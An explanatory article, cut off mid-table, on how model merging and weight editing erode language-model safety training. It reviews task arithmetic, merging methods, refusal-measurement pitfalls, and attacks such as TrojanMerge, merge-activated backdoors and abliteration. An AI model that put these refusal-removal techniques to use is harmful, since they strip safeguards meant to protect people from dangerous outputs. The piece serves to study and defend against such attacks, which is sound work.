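# How model merging and weight editing can remove safety training or expose private data in language models

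## What model merging and weight editing are

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that make up each network, usually without further training. Weight editing directly changes those numbers in a single network. Both practices spread among users of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, after companies began to publish them for download. Both can weaken or erase the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and a merged model can also reveal personal data that one of its source models memorised.

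### Weights, training and release

A language model is a large mathematical function that computes how a text is likely to continue, one fragment at a time. Its weights are the numbers inside that function, often billions of them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes them as the parameters that define how the model behaves.

Developers set the weights in stages. They first train the network on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model that is fluent and well informed but does not reliably refuse requests. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of examples so that the model learns, for example, to follow instructions or solve maths problems. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and protect private data. A model that has gone through it is aligned in this narrow sense.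 Safety training changes the same weights that hold the model's grammar and arithmetic, so refusal is not stored in a separate part of the file.

What outsiders can do to those weights depends on how the developer releases the model. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, defines a closed model as one that users reach only through the developer's own interface, which lets the developer update, restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a downloadable file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on, and that nobody can recall. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the deployer of a closed model can also surround it with content filters, whereas an open-weight model's safeguards can be removed quickly and cheaply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that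 advanced open-weight systems trail the best closed ones by only several months.

### The task vector and the merge formula

Suppose two people download the same base model and fine-tune it separately, one for safety and one for maths. Each now has a file of the same length as the original, with many of the numbers nudged a little. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed subtracting the original from the fine-tuned version, number by number. They named the difference a task vector:

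task vector = fine-tuned weights − base weights

To merge several models, one multiplies each task vector by a number of one's choosing, the merging coefficient, and adds the results to the base:

merged weights = base weights + the sum of (coefficient × task vector)

With a single task vector and a coefficient of 1, the formula gives the fine-tuned model. A coefficient of 0 leaves the base model unchanged, and a negative coefficient moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

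A model with only two weights is enough to show what can happen to safety training. Let the base be (2, 1). The safety update is (0, 2), so the safety-trained model sits at (2, 3). The maths update is (1, −1), which puts the maths model at (3, 0). With both coefficients at 0.5, the merge is

(2, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) + 0.5 × (1, −1) = (2.5, 1.5)

Safety training alone moved the second weight by 2, but in the merged model it has moved by only 0.5. The coefficient halves the safety update whatever else goes into the merge, which reduces the movement by 1. The maths update moves the same weight in the opposite direction, which reduces it by another 0.5. The merge weakened the safety update even though nobody was trying to undo it. A real model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights, so keeping a quarter of the movement need not mean keeping a quarter of the refusals. Only a test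 of the merged model can show how many remain.

Task vectors can also be subtracted. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic internet comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Adding a random vector instead changed almost nothing, so the edit's direction mattered, not just its size. A safety vector applies the same idea to refusals. It is the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of a less safe counterpart. Abliteration, another kind of weight edit, stops the weights from writing along the internal direction that separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers.

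This arithmetic works only on compatible networks. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey of the field, names a shared base model as the most important condition. The architectures must also match, because the formula pairs numbers by position. When a network is trained from scratch, its internal units take on jobs in an arbitrary order, and one can shuffle the units of a layer without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained separately from scratch may therefore do the same thing with their units in different orders, and their average is usually useless. Fine-tuning from a common base keeps the units in matching positions.

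Song and Zheng also give a bound on the damage from averaging two models. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for their weights, and call the error that training tries to reduce the loss. Then, if the loss surface is smooth,

loss of the average − mean of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how sharply the surface can curve and the last term is the squared distance between the models. Models from one base lie close together, so the bound is tight. It is less comforting for safety than it looks. The comparison is with the mean of the two parents, and if one parent answers harmful requests freely, that mean is already poor.

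### Four merging methods

Linear averaging takes the plain or weighted mean of the models' weights. For two models, *SimMerge* (2026) defines it as (1 − α) times one model's weights plus α times the other's, usually with α = 0.5. When the models have the same base and their shares of the average add up to 1, linear averaging is equivalent to the merge formula.

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) merges two models by interpolating between their weights along an arc instead of a straight line. The midpoint of a straight line between two vectors that point in different directions tends to be too short, and the arc avoids this shrinkage. SLERP handles only two models at a time, according to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026), so larger merges must be done pair by pair.

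*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method designed to stop merged models from interfering with one another, as the maths update interferes with the safety update above. TIES first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector. For each weight, it then compares the total upward movement with the total downward movement and chooses the direction with the larger total. It averages only the changes in that direction.

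*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, short for "drop and rescale". DARE sets a random share p of the changes in each task vector to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected size of the update the same. One of the other methods then merges the thinned vectors.

Here is the two-weight example under each method. SLERP goes halfway along the arc, TIES runs without trimming and at full strength, and DARE drops each change with probability one half before merging with coefficients of 0.5.

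| Model | Weights | Movement of the second weight from the base |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training alone | (2, 3) | 2 |
| Linear averaging | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| SLERP | about (2.84, 1.70) | about 0.70 |
| TIES | (3, 3) | 2 |
| DARE | first weight 2 or 3; second weight 0, 1, 2 or 3 | between −1 and 2, on average 0.5 |

TIES keeps the whole safety change here because +2 outweighs −1. If the maths update had lowered the second weight by 3, the elected sign would have been negative and TIES would have removed the safety change from that weight. TIES can therefore preserve more or less of the safety training than a plain average does, depending on the other updates in the merge.

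TIES and DARE can discard most of the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights because many of them are redundant. Yadav and colleagues kept only the largest 20% of the changes in eleven task-specific models and found that the models performed about as well on average as the full versions. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the changes, and in some cases 99%, with little loss. These changes were small, typically within 0.002. DARE stopped working on models that had gone through long further pre-training, where changes reached about 0.03. The language models in these tests followed instructions, did maths or wrote code. Yu and colleagues did not measure refusals, so we can't assume that safety training would survive the same treatment.

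### Why people merge

Merging requires few resources. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library that runs on ordinary processors with limited memory and that people have used to make thousands of merged models. Merging requires the weight files but not the training data, so people can merge a model that a stranger trained on a private collection. The merged model takes no more computation to run than any one of the models that went into it, whereas keeping several specialized models separate means running all of them.

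People merge models to combine their skills. When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors for image classification, the merged models kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models. Harder combinations lose more performance. For T5-Large, a Google text model, Yadav and colleagues report an average score of 88.8 for the separate fine-tuned models, 76.9 for a TIES merge of them and 59.6 for plain averaging.

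Those experiments used specialists that the researchers had trained on clearly separate tasks, which people who merge public models seldom have. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random subsets using six methods and tested the results on sixteen general benchmarks. Only the simple merge formula improved reliably on the base model, and the gain was generally under 1%. With just two models in the merge, it beat the base about half the time. People who accept a security risk to merge models therefore often get only a modest benefit, though a merge could still be worth making for one particular skill, since the study measured general ability.

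### The owner, the accidental user and the victim

The same loss of refusals can come about in three quite different situations, and a defence that suits one may be pointless in another.

Someone who has a copy of a model can strip its safety training on purpose. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. They used fine-tuning, which merging and weight editing don't require. The owner has every weight on a private machine and can try again after each failure, so a defence has to withstand repeated attempts by someone who can change any part of the model.

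A user can also lose the safety training by accident, as in the two-weight example. Fine-tuning has the same problem. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also cites Qi and colleagues, who found that training on entirely harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Since this user isn't trying to get around a safeguard, a warning or a better merging method would help. So would a safety test on the finished model, if the user thinks to run one.

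The victim of a malicious contributor is in a worse position. The contributor publishes a model with a hidden fault that appears only after merging, and hopes that others will merge it. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies source models that each refuse harmful requests but produce a merged model that does not. The fault may also be a backdoor, which has no effect until an input contains a chosen trigger, or a way to extract personal data that another source model memorised. The victim wants a safe model and would cooperate with any check, but checking the downloaded model by itself may not be enough. The contributor has to guess which models the victim will merge it with and at what coefficients.

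### How researchers count harmful answers

Most experiments in this field report a harmful response rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. It is also called the harmful score or attack success rate. Li and colleagues, for example, measure it on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, so a model that gives harmful answers to 52 of them scores 10%.

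An attack's measured success rate depends on the judge that decides which answers count as successes. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, or another language model with written instructions. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight such judges the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator put the two models at 4.2% and 5.0%. One judge graded harm from 1 to 5, and its rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3% when only grade 5 counted as a success, rather than grades 3 to 5.

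Two of the judges even disagreed about which model was the more vulnerable. One had overlooked many harmful answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews. The other had flagged refusals as harmful, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. (Only the second judge's difference between the models survived a statistical correction for multiple comparisons.)

The choice of requests matters as much. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests that models had answered 31% to 52% of the time with no attack. Some were innocuous, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. The number of tries matters too. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 1% of the time, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one, so counting any success among many tries gives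 a far higher rate than taking a single answer.

Even with identical requests and one try each, a judge can make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected rate as

measured rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

Two models that actually answer the same share of requests can get different scores, even if the judge is right 80% of the time for both. Suppose each model answers half of the requests. If the judge catches 90% of one model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, that model scores 60%. If the judge catches 76% of the other model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, that model scores 46%.

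Chouldechova and colleagues analyze only attacks through prompts, but the problem with judges also applies to models with altered weights and may well be worse there. A poorly done merge can make a model's answers incoherent, and a judge that looks only for refusal phrases will count those incoherent answers as harmful.

Large differences in attack scores are more reliable than small ones. Wan and colleagues also compared an attack that adds a string of text to the request with one that suppresses the refusal direction inside the model. The second attack scored 58 to 91 points higher, depending on which of the eight judges did the scoring. A difference that large within one experiment is hard to attribute to the choice of judge, whereas a three-point gap between two papers is almost meaningless.

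## Ordinary merging of aligned and less aligned models

In the two-weight example, a merge unintentionally cancelled three quarters of the safety update. Experiments on real models show that merging can weaken refusals in the same way, but it doesn't always. Some merged models refuse about as well as their best source, while others answer more harmful requests than any of their sources. Some of the source models in these experiments were less safe than others, often because their makers had trained them for maths, medicine or code and not for refusing, but nobody had hidden a fault in any of them.

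### The first measurements

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) made what they believe were the first measurements of refusals in merged models. They sent each model 1,733 unsafe requests from the public BeaverTails collection and used Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to label the answers. Their alignment score is the percentage of answers labelled safe, so a score of 90 means a harmful response rate of 10%.

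The experiments used two pairs of models. The first paired Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model from the French company Mistral, with MAmmoTH2, which specialises in science and maths. The second paired Meta's chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical specialist. In both pairs, the chat model was much safer and the specialist knew more about its field, so merging them might combine the safety of one with the expertise of the other. The table shows the results of merging with TIES.

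| Model | Mistral pair: alignment | Mistral pair: science accuracy | Llama 3 pair: alignment | Llama 3 pair: biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist alone | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| Merge, most accurate of many settings | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| Merge, automatic search on specialist questions | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Merge, automatic search on specialist and safety questions | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |

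For the third row, Hammoud and colleagues systematically tried many settings and kept the merge with the best accuracy in the specialist's field. Both merges were more accurate than either of their parents but less safe than the chat model. The size of the safety loss is hard to predict from the parents. The Mistral merge scored below its parents' average alignment of 78.2, while the Llama 3 merge scored 16 points above its parents' average of 73.1, even though one of them, OpenBioLLM, was the least safe of the four parent models. Switching to SLERP raised the Mistral merge's alignment slightly, to 75.1, and lowered the Llama 3 merge's to 82.3.

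The fourth row is more worrying. An automated search chose the coefficients without safety as an objective, and the resulting Mistral merge scored 61.6, making it less safe than MAmmoTH2 alone. When Hammoud and colleagues added a third model, WizardMath, the same kind of search produced a merge that scored 49.1, while the least safe of its three sources scored 65.0.

They found a similar case in public use, a merge of seven 7-billion-parameter models that had more than 3,000 downloads by June 2024. The merge scored 53.0, below all of its sources, which scored between 61.8 and 93.0. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the same pattern in *LED-Merging*, using a different set of requests, HarmBench. Mistral's chat model gave harmful answers to 54.75% of these requests and a maths model built on Mistral to 46%, but a TIES merge of the two gave harmful answers to 62%.

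The cause is uncertain. Refusing may depend on many weights having changed together, in which case a merge that keeps only some of those changes could refuse less than either parent. Neither group tested this. Whatever the cause, a merged model can be less safe than its least safe source.

### Choosing coefficients with safety in view

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Hammoud and colleagues propose. It changes only how the merging methods' settings are chosen, treating safety as one more skill that the merged model has to show.

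The method first builds a set of safety examples. An uncensored model, which doesn't refuse requests, generates harmful questions. All the source models respond to them, and Llama Guard 2 identifies the refusals. The method keeps one randomly chosen refusal for each question and discards any question that no source model refused. The specialist models then generate questions and answers in their own fields to form a second set. Each set has 1,000 examples.

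An evolutionary search then looks for good coefficients. It proposes a batch of settings, builds a merged model from each, and measures how well each one reproduces the stored refusals and the stored specialist answers:

total error = error on refusals + α × error on specialist answers

The search then tries a new batch of settings close to the best of the last one, and repeats this, usually for 100 steps. The number α sets how much the specialist answers count. Hammoud and colleagues used 0.3. Raising it to 1 cut the alignment of the Llama 3 merge from 96.0 to 88.9 and didn't improve its accuracy. A search took about 45 minutes on four data-centre graphics processors. That is much less computing than training takes, but far more than a plain merge, which needs a few minutes of ordinary computing.

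The safety-aware merge of the Mistral pair was both safer and slightly more accurate than the merge found by trying many settings. With the Llama 3 pair, the safety-aware merge raised alignment by 6.7 points and lowered accuracy by half a point. In these two pairs, then, much of the safety loss was not necessary to keep the specialist's skill. Other coefficients gave nearly the same skill with more refusals, but a search that ignored safety would not favor them.

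Data quality explains some of the improvement over the domain-only search, though. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the specialists' self-written questions with real biology and medicine questions, the search that ignored safety reached an alignment of 89.7 instead of 79.8, while the safety-aware search barely changed, at 96.2. Better data therefore closed more than half of the gap without any safety examples. The researchers also used Llama Guard 2 both to select the refusals that guided the search and to grade the finished models. A merge that suited Llama Guard 2 would have scored well even if people disagreed with the classifier's labels.

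The method is also limited to the merged models that a given set of sources can produce. For the Mistral pair, the best of these scored 78.3, 13 points below the chat model. Hammoud and colleagues say that at least one source has to be well aligned already. The section on two models that pass safety tests and fail once merged covers how the method handles a deliberately planted fault. The section on adding and subtracting a safety update covers the reverse use of merging, which is to restore lost refusals.

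The *LED-Merging* method of Ma and colleagues restricts which weights each update may change. It estimates which weights matter most to safety and which to each skill, and where two updates both lay claim to a weight, neither gets to change it. On the Mistral pair this brought the harmful response rate down to 16%, far below both parents. But the merge solved only 50.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The chat model alone solved 50.2% and the maths model 75.4%. On that test the method made the merge safer while passing on practically none of the skill that was the reason for merging. (It did somewhat better on a harder maths test, at 14.2% against the chat model's 9.7%.)

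### Merges of models with one aligned parent

Merging can also leave refusals almost untouched. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) started from six safety-trained chat models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They fine-tuned each one separately on five ordinary datasets of instructions, code and maths, then merged every pair of the resulting models, giving ten merges per chat model. The average harmful response rates on AdvBench were between 0.0 and 0.04, which is at most 4% even if those figures are fractions rather than percentages.

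Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, report something similar for merges of five models. They trained five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct on different sets of human or machine preferences and combined them with a dozen merging methods. The original Llama model had a safety score of 91.2, and the merged models scored between 88 and 92. With Mistral's chat model, the score rose from 78.1 to between 80 and 84. Some of the five versions had received extra safety training, so the rise shouldn't be attributed to merging itself.

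These results fit with the losses in the first table once one asks where the safety training sits in the merge formula. In the two-weight example, safety training and maths training each started from the raw base model. Suppose instead that the maths training starts from the safety-trained model, (2, 3), and makes the same change, (1, −1). The safety-trained model is now the base of the merge, and adding the maths update at half strength gives

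(2, 3) + 0.5 × (1, −1) = (2.5, 2.5)

The second weight keeps 1.5 of the 2 points that safety training had added, while the earlier merge kept only 0.5. The safety update is already part of the base, so no coefficient shrinks it. The only loss is what the maths training undid.

A specialist without safety training is a different matter, even if one merges it into an aligned chat model. In the original example the maths model sat at (3, 0). Subtracting the aligned model from it gives

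(3, 0) − (2, 3) = (1, −3)

This task vector is the maths update minus the entire safety update. Adding half of it to the aligned model therefore adds half the maths update and removes half the safety update. Hammoud and colleagues used the chat models as the starting points for their merges, so merging in any specialist trained from the raw base model would have removed safety training in the same way.

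The near-zero rates offer limited reassurance because AdvBench requests are blunt and the fine-tuning was light, with a single pass over each dataset. The merges also inherited weaknesses. Zhe and colleagues found that a single adversarial text could defeat the refusals of many merges built on one chat model, but worked much less well on merges built on another.

### Interpolating back towards the base model

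Some people deliberately merge an aligned model with its own unaligned base. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* to reduce overconfidence. The training that turns a base model into an instruct model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful ones, also makes it overconfident. On a set of very hard science questions, this training raised the average confidence of Google's Gemma 3 models from around 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy. A merge halfway between the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B had half the calibration error of the instruct model on a broad knowledge test and was more accurate than either version.

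The merge formula here has one task vector, which contains all the changes the developer made to the base model, and a coefficient that runs from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the instruct model). Hu and colleagues measured safety at intervals of 0.1 between the two. They used ToxiGen, a test for toxic text on which higher scores are safer, and WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or break into computers.

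Toxicity got worse very quickly. Gemma 3 12B scored 86.4 on ToxiGen as an instruct model and 43.2 as a base model. At a coefficient of 0.9 it scored 58.2, so it lost about two thirds of the difference when moved a tenth of the way back to the base model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B fell from 82.8 to 58.1 over the same step. Hu and colleagues don't explain the steep drop, and most other scores changed far more gradually, so somebody should repeat the measurement before relying on the exact figures.

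Hazardous knowledge scores on WMDP stayed nearly flat, within about three points for Gemma and four for Qwen. This would be expected if the models learned these facts before safety training and kept them afterwards. WMDP measures what a model knows, not whether it would share it, so the flat scores don't show that the merged models still refused dangerous requests. ToxiGen doesn't measure such refusals either.

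Hu and colleagues argue that merging an instruct model with its public base model adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model and any merge of the two is at least as safe as the base alone. They call the base model a "safety floor" for this reason.

Their own results don't fully support this. All nine Qwen merges scored below the Qwen base on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. The gaps are small, and neighbouring merges are so similar that the nine hardly count as separate tests. But the arithmetic of merging doesn't guarantee that a merge will stay above the base, and some of the merges described earlier scored below all their sources.

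A more serious objection is that two models with the same toxicity score can differ greatly in how useful they are to a user. The Gemma 3 12B base and the halfway merge had nearly equal ToxiGen scores, 43.2 and 43.3, but on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the base got 19.4% right and the merge got 47.5%. At a coefficient of 0.9, the merge got 76.2%, almost as much as the instruct model. A person who wanted harmful help would get more of it from a model that follows instructions than from a base model that may just continue the text of the prompt.

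The floor argument holds for someone who means harm and has the skill to fine-tune, because they can already train the public base model to follow instructions without refusing. The merge is only a small convenience for them. For a company that offers a merged model to customers, the relevant comparison is the instruct model, which those customers would otherwise have used. Compared with that model, the halfway merge of Gemma lost 43 points on ToxiGen.

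The argument also covers only merges of a developer's base model with the same developer's instruct model. Once a merge includes a third party's model, the risk can exceed that of the public base. The third party may have trained its model to comply with harmful requests, taught it dangerous material absent from the base's training data, or fine-tuned it on private records that it memorised. The merged model may inherit behaviour or information that was not available to people who had only the base.

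### A large update against a small one

Merging two models can weaken their safety behaviour even when both have had safety training. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google chat model. One learned to grade medical requests on a four-step scale of harmfulness, and the other learned to refuse harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. A good hospital assistant would need both abilities to recognise how dangerous a request is and refuse the worst ones.

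Choudhary and colleagues merged the two models with equal coefficients. With each of the four methods, the merged model kept the refusals but lost the grading. The right half of the table comes from a second run, described below, in which both models were trained on the same amount of data.

| Model | Correct grades (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Equal data: correct grades (%) | Equal data: jailbreaks refused (%) |
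|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Linear averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

Random guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, so scores below 1% suggest that the TIES and DARE merges had mostly stopped giving usable grades. The merges also refused between 19% and 27% of harmless requests, compared with about 7% for the original chat model. All four merges would have looked successful in a test that measured only refusals of harmful requests.

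The two updates were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposites, was 0.011. But in every layer, the refusal update was four to five times as large as the grading update. Choudhary and colleagues think this is why the grading update had less effect on the merged model. To see how this could happen, suppose refusal training raised a single weight by 0.9 and grading training lowered it by 0.2.

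Linear averaging gives (0.9 − 0.2) / 2 = +0.35. The weight moves the wrong way for grading, but the smaller update still has some effect, because the result would have been +0.45 without it. TIES compares 0.9 upward with 0.2 downward, keeps the upward change and drops the downward one. The result is +0.9, so the grading update has no effect on this weight. Across the real models, the refusal update prevailed in 73.5% of such conflicts. This matches the table, in which linear averaging kept a little of the grading ability and TIES kept none.

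The imbalance in training data can't fully explain why grading collapsed. The refusal model had trained on 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000, so Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples and merged again. The number of large changes in its update fell about fortyfold, but grading still collapsed under linear averaging, SLERP and TIES. Under DARE, the result reversed. Grading recovered to 20.0%, still worse than guessing, and refusals dropped to 29.2%.

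Choudhary and colleagues read the rerun as support for their view that update size decides which ability survives. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as they point out, the retrained refusal model had a smaller update and was also worse at refusing before merging (77.0% against 88.0%), so either difference could explain the result. Rescaling the original updates to the same size and merging those would be a cleaner test, which they leave to later work.

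Every merge used a coefficient of 0.5, so the experiment also doesn't rule out the possibility that grading on a four-step scale may fail at half strength whatever else is in the merge. Adding half of the grading update to the unchanged chat model, without the refusal update, would have tested this. The experiment covered only one small model and one pair of skills, so its result is best taken as a warning that a merge can preserve refusals and still lose a related safety skill.

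### What decides the outcome

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made each merge by adding a single update to one of three chat models. The update came either from maths training or from a previously published "uncensored" version of the same chat model, whose refusals had been removed by abliteration. Combining these options with four merging methods and five coefficients produced 120 merges. They tested each merge on 400 HarmBench requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two separate classifiers agreed that it was. The table gives the harmful response rates for the simple merge formula.

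| Chat model | Update added | Coefficient 0 (no merge) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Maths | 19.5% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Uncensored | 19.5% | 26.8% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Uncensored | 17.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 53.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Maths | 48.3% | 51.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Uncensored | 48.3% | 50.7% | 59.0% | 65.2% |

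The choice of source models makes the largest difference. At a coefficient of 0.6, Qwen answered 10% of the harmful requests with the maths update and 46% with the uncensored update. The apparent safety gain from the maths update is mostly a scoring error. It came largely from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and a stricter check of those answers removed it.

Even the maths update made Mistral's chat model refuse less often. At a coefficient of 1, the merge is the maths model itself, and it answered 65.2% of harmful prompts, so the damage happened during the maths training. Qi and colleagues had similarly found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Merging carried the damage into a new model. The uncensored updates also came from models that had lost their refusals before the merge.

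The coefficient determines how much of that damage carries over to the merged model. At 0.2, the uncensored update raised Llama's rate by about one point, and at 1.0 it raised the rate by 36 points. Equal coefficients give two updates equal influence only when the updates are about the same size. In the merges of the two Gemma models, both updates had a coefficient of 0.5, but the refusal update moved the weights four to five times as far as the grading update did.

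The four merging methods stayed within 3.5 points of one another in these 120 merges. The design almost guaranteed this, because with only one update, linear averaging and the merge formula are the same calculation and TIES has no conflicts to resolve. The method may matter much more when there are several updates. In the *LED-Merging* experiments, merges of Llama 3's chat model with a coding model gave harmful response rates of 17.25%, 38% and 45% under three methods. Ma and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately, so some of that spread may be due to coefficients.

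Anyone planning a merge can check most of this beforehand. Testing each source model's refusals takes one run per model, and comparing the sizes of the updates requires only the weight files. The merged model also needs its own test, because many merges turned out worse than all of their source models. Song and Zheng add that a merged model's safety may vary with its capability, so a single overall score could hide a weakness.

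Plain harmful requests are not enough to test whether a merged model is safe. Google's Gemma 2 9B, merged with a maths update, gave harmful answers to only 2% of them, the lowest rate among the six chat models in the study of 120 merges. When the team wrapped the requests in public jailbreaks, the merged model answered 60%. The unmerged Gemma answered 64%, so the weakness existed before the merge, and plain requests alone would not have revealed it in either model.

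## Two models that pass safety tests and fail once merged

The merges described so far lost refusals by accident, and testing each source model would have revealed much of the problem in advance. In April 2026, Li and colleagues presented TrojanMerge, an attack designed to get past such tests. An attacker publishes two models that each refuse most harmful requests, but merging them produces a model that answers most of those requests.

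### Why the average of two safe models can be unsafe

Merging two safe models can produce an unsafe one because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Each layer transforms the results of the one before, so a model halfway between two others may behave like neither. If behaviour did change in proportion to the weights, the merged model's harmful response rate would fall between those of its source models, and would be low whenever both of theirs were.

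Suppose a model has only one weight and is unsafe only when that weight is between −1 and 1. Models with weights of −3 and 3 are both safe, so no test of either one, however thorough, will find anything wrong. Averaging their weights gives 0, which is in the middle of the unsafe range.

The proportions of the merge matter too. If the model at −3 has a share s of the average, the merged weight is

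s × (−3) + (1 − s) × 3 = 3 − 6s

which is unsafe for any s between one third and two thirds. With a 90:10 split the merged weight is −2.4, and the model is safe again. The example shows only the principle. It is not how Li and colleagues built their models.

Safe source models would guarantee safe averages only if the safe settings of the weights formed a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region never leaves it. Researchers check for a similar property with the loss barrier, which *Model Merging* (2026) uses to tell whether the line between two good models crosses a worse region:

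loss barrier = highest loss on the line between the models − mean of the two models' losses

*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) states that loss is usually highest near the midpoint of the line between two networks. Its experiments, on image classifiers, concern the ends of that line. About a tenth of the way along, accuracy was slightly higher than at the nearer end, by an average of 0.18 percentage points in one set of networks, before it dropped towards the middle. Good results close to either model are therefore weak evidence that an equal mix will perform well.

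Song and Zheng's bound guarantees a low loss barrier only for models that are close together, and an attacker can choose how far apart the models are. The loss may also be measured on ordinary text, where a model can still do well after it has stopped refusing harmful requests.

The same problem occurs in other fields. *When Openness Fails* (2025) describes system safety, an engineering discipline used in aerospace and car-making, which treats safety as a property of the whole system because working parts can still interact badly. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that when a forbidden goal requires two capabilities, two AI agents with one capability each can reach it together even though neither can alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that a person can misuse separate language models by giving the hard but innocent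 parts of a task to a strong, safe model and the easy, malicious parts to a weak, unsafe one. These results don't prove anything about averaged weights, since the agents and models stay separate. Merging also has the advantage of producing one finished model that somebody can test.

### How TrojanMerge works and what it did

Li and colleagues started with a change to the weights that would make a merged model stop refusing harmful requests. They split that change between two source models so that each model alone would still refuse and keep most of its general ability. Merging the two models recombines the change. The merged model then answers plainly worded harmful requests from anyone, without needing a trigger.

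*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explored models that look harmless alone and produce a compromised merge eight months before Li and colleagues wrote that no existing work had done so. In the more familiar case, one bad model spoils the merge. Wang and colleagues instead trained groups of models so that a backdoor appeared only after merging. The backdoor succeeded no more often than random guessing would in the separate models, but close to 100% of the time in the merged model. They tested their backdoors on tasks such as sorting images and film reviews into categories, while TrojanMerge targets refusals in general.

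Li and colleagues tested three families of open-weight models: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. From each family they took the chat model and a second instruction-following model. Their count of nine models includes the three base models, so there were only three pairs to merge. The table gives the harmful response rate on AdvBench and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The merges in the table use the simple merge formula.

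| Model | Llama 2: harmful (%) | Llama 2: MMLU (%) | Llama 3: harmful (%) | Llama 3: MMLU (%) | Mistral: harmful (%) | Mistral: MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, original | 3.1 | 46.8 | 1.0 | 65.6 | 25.0 | 64.1 |
| Chat model, altered | 26.3 | 39.2 | 23.3 | 57.1 | 23.1 | 48.1 |
| Second model, original | 8.1 | 51.7 | 1.9 | 65.0 | 21.9 | 64.1 |
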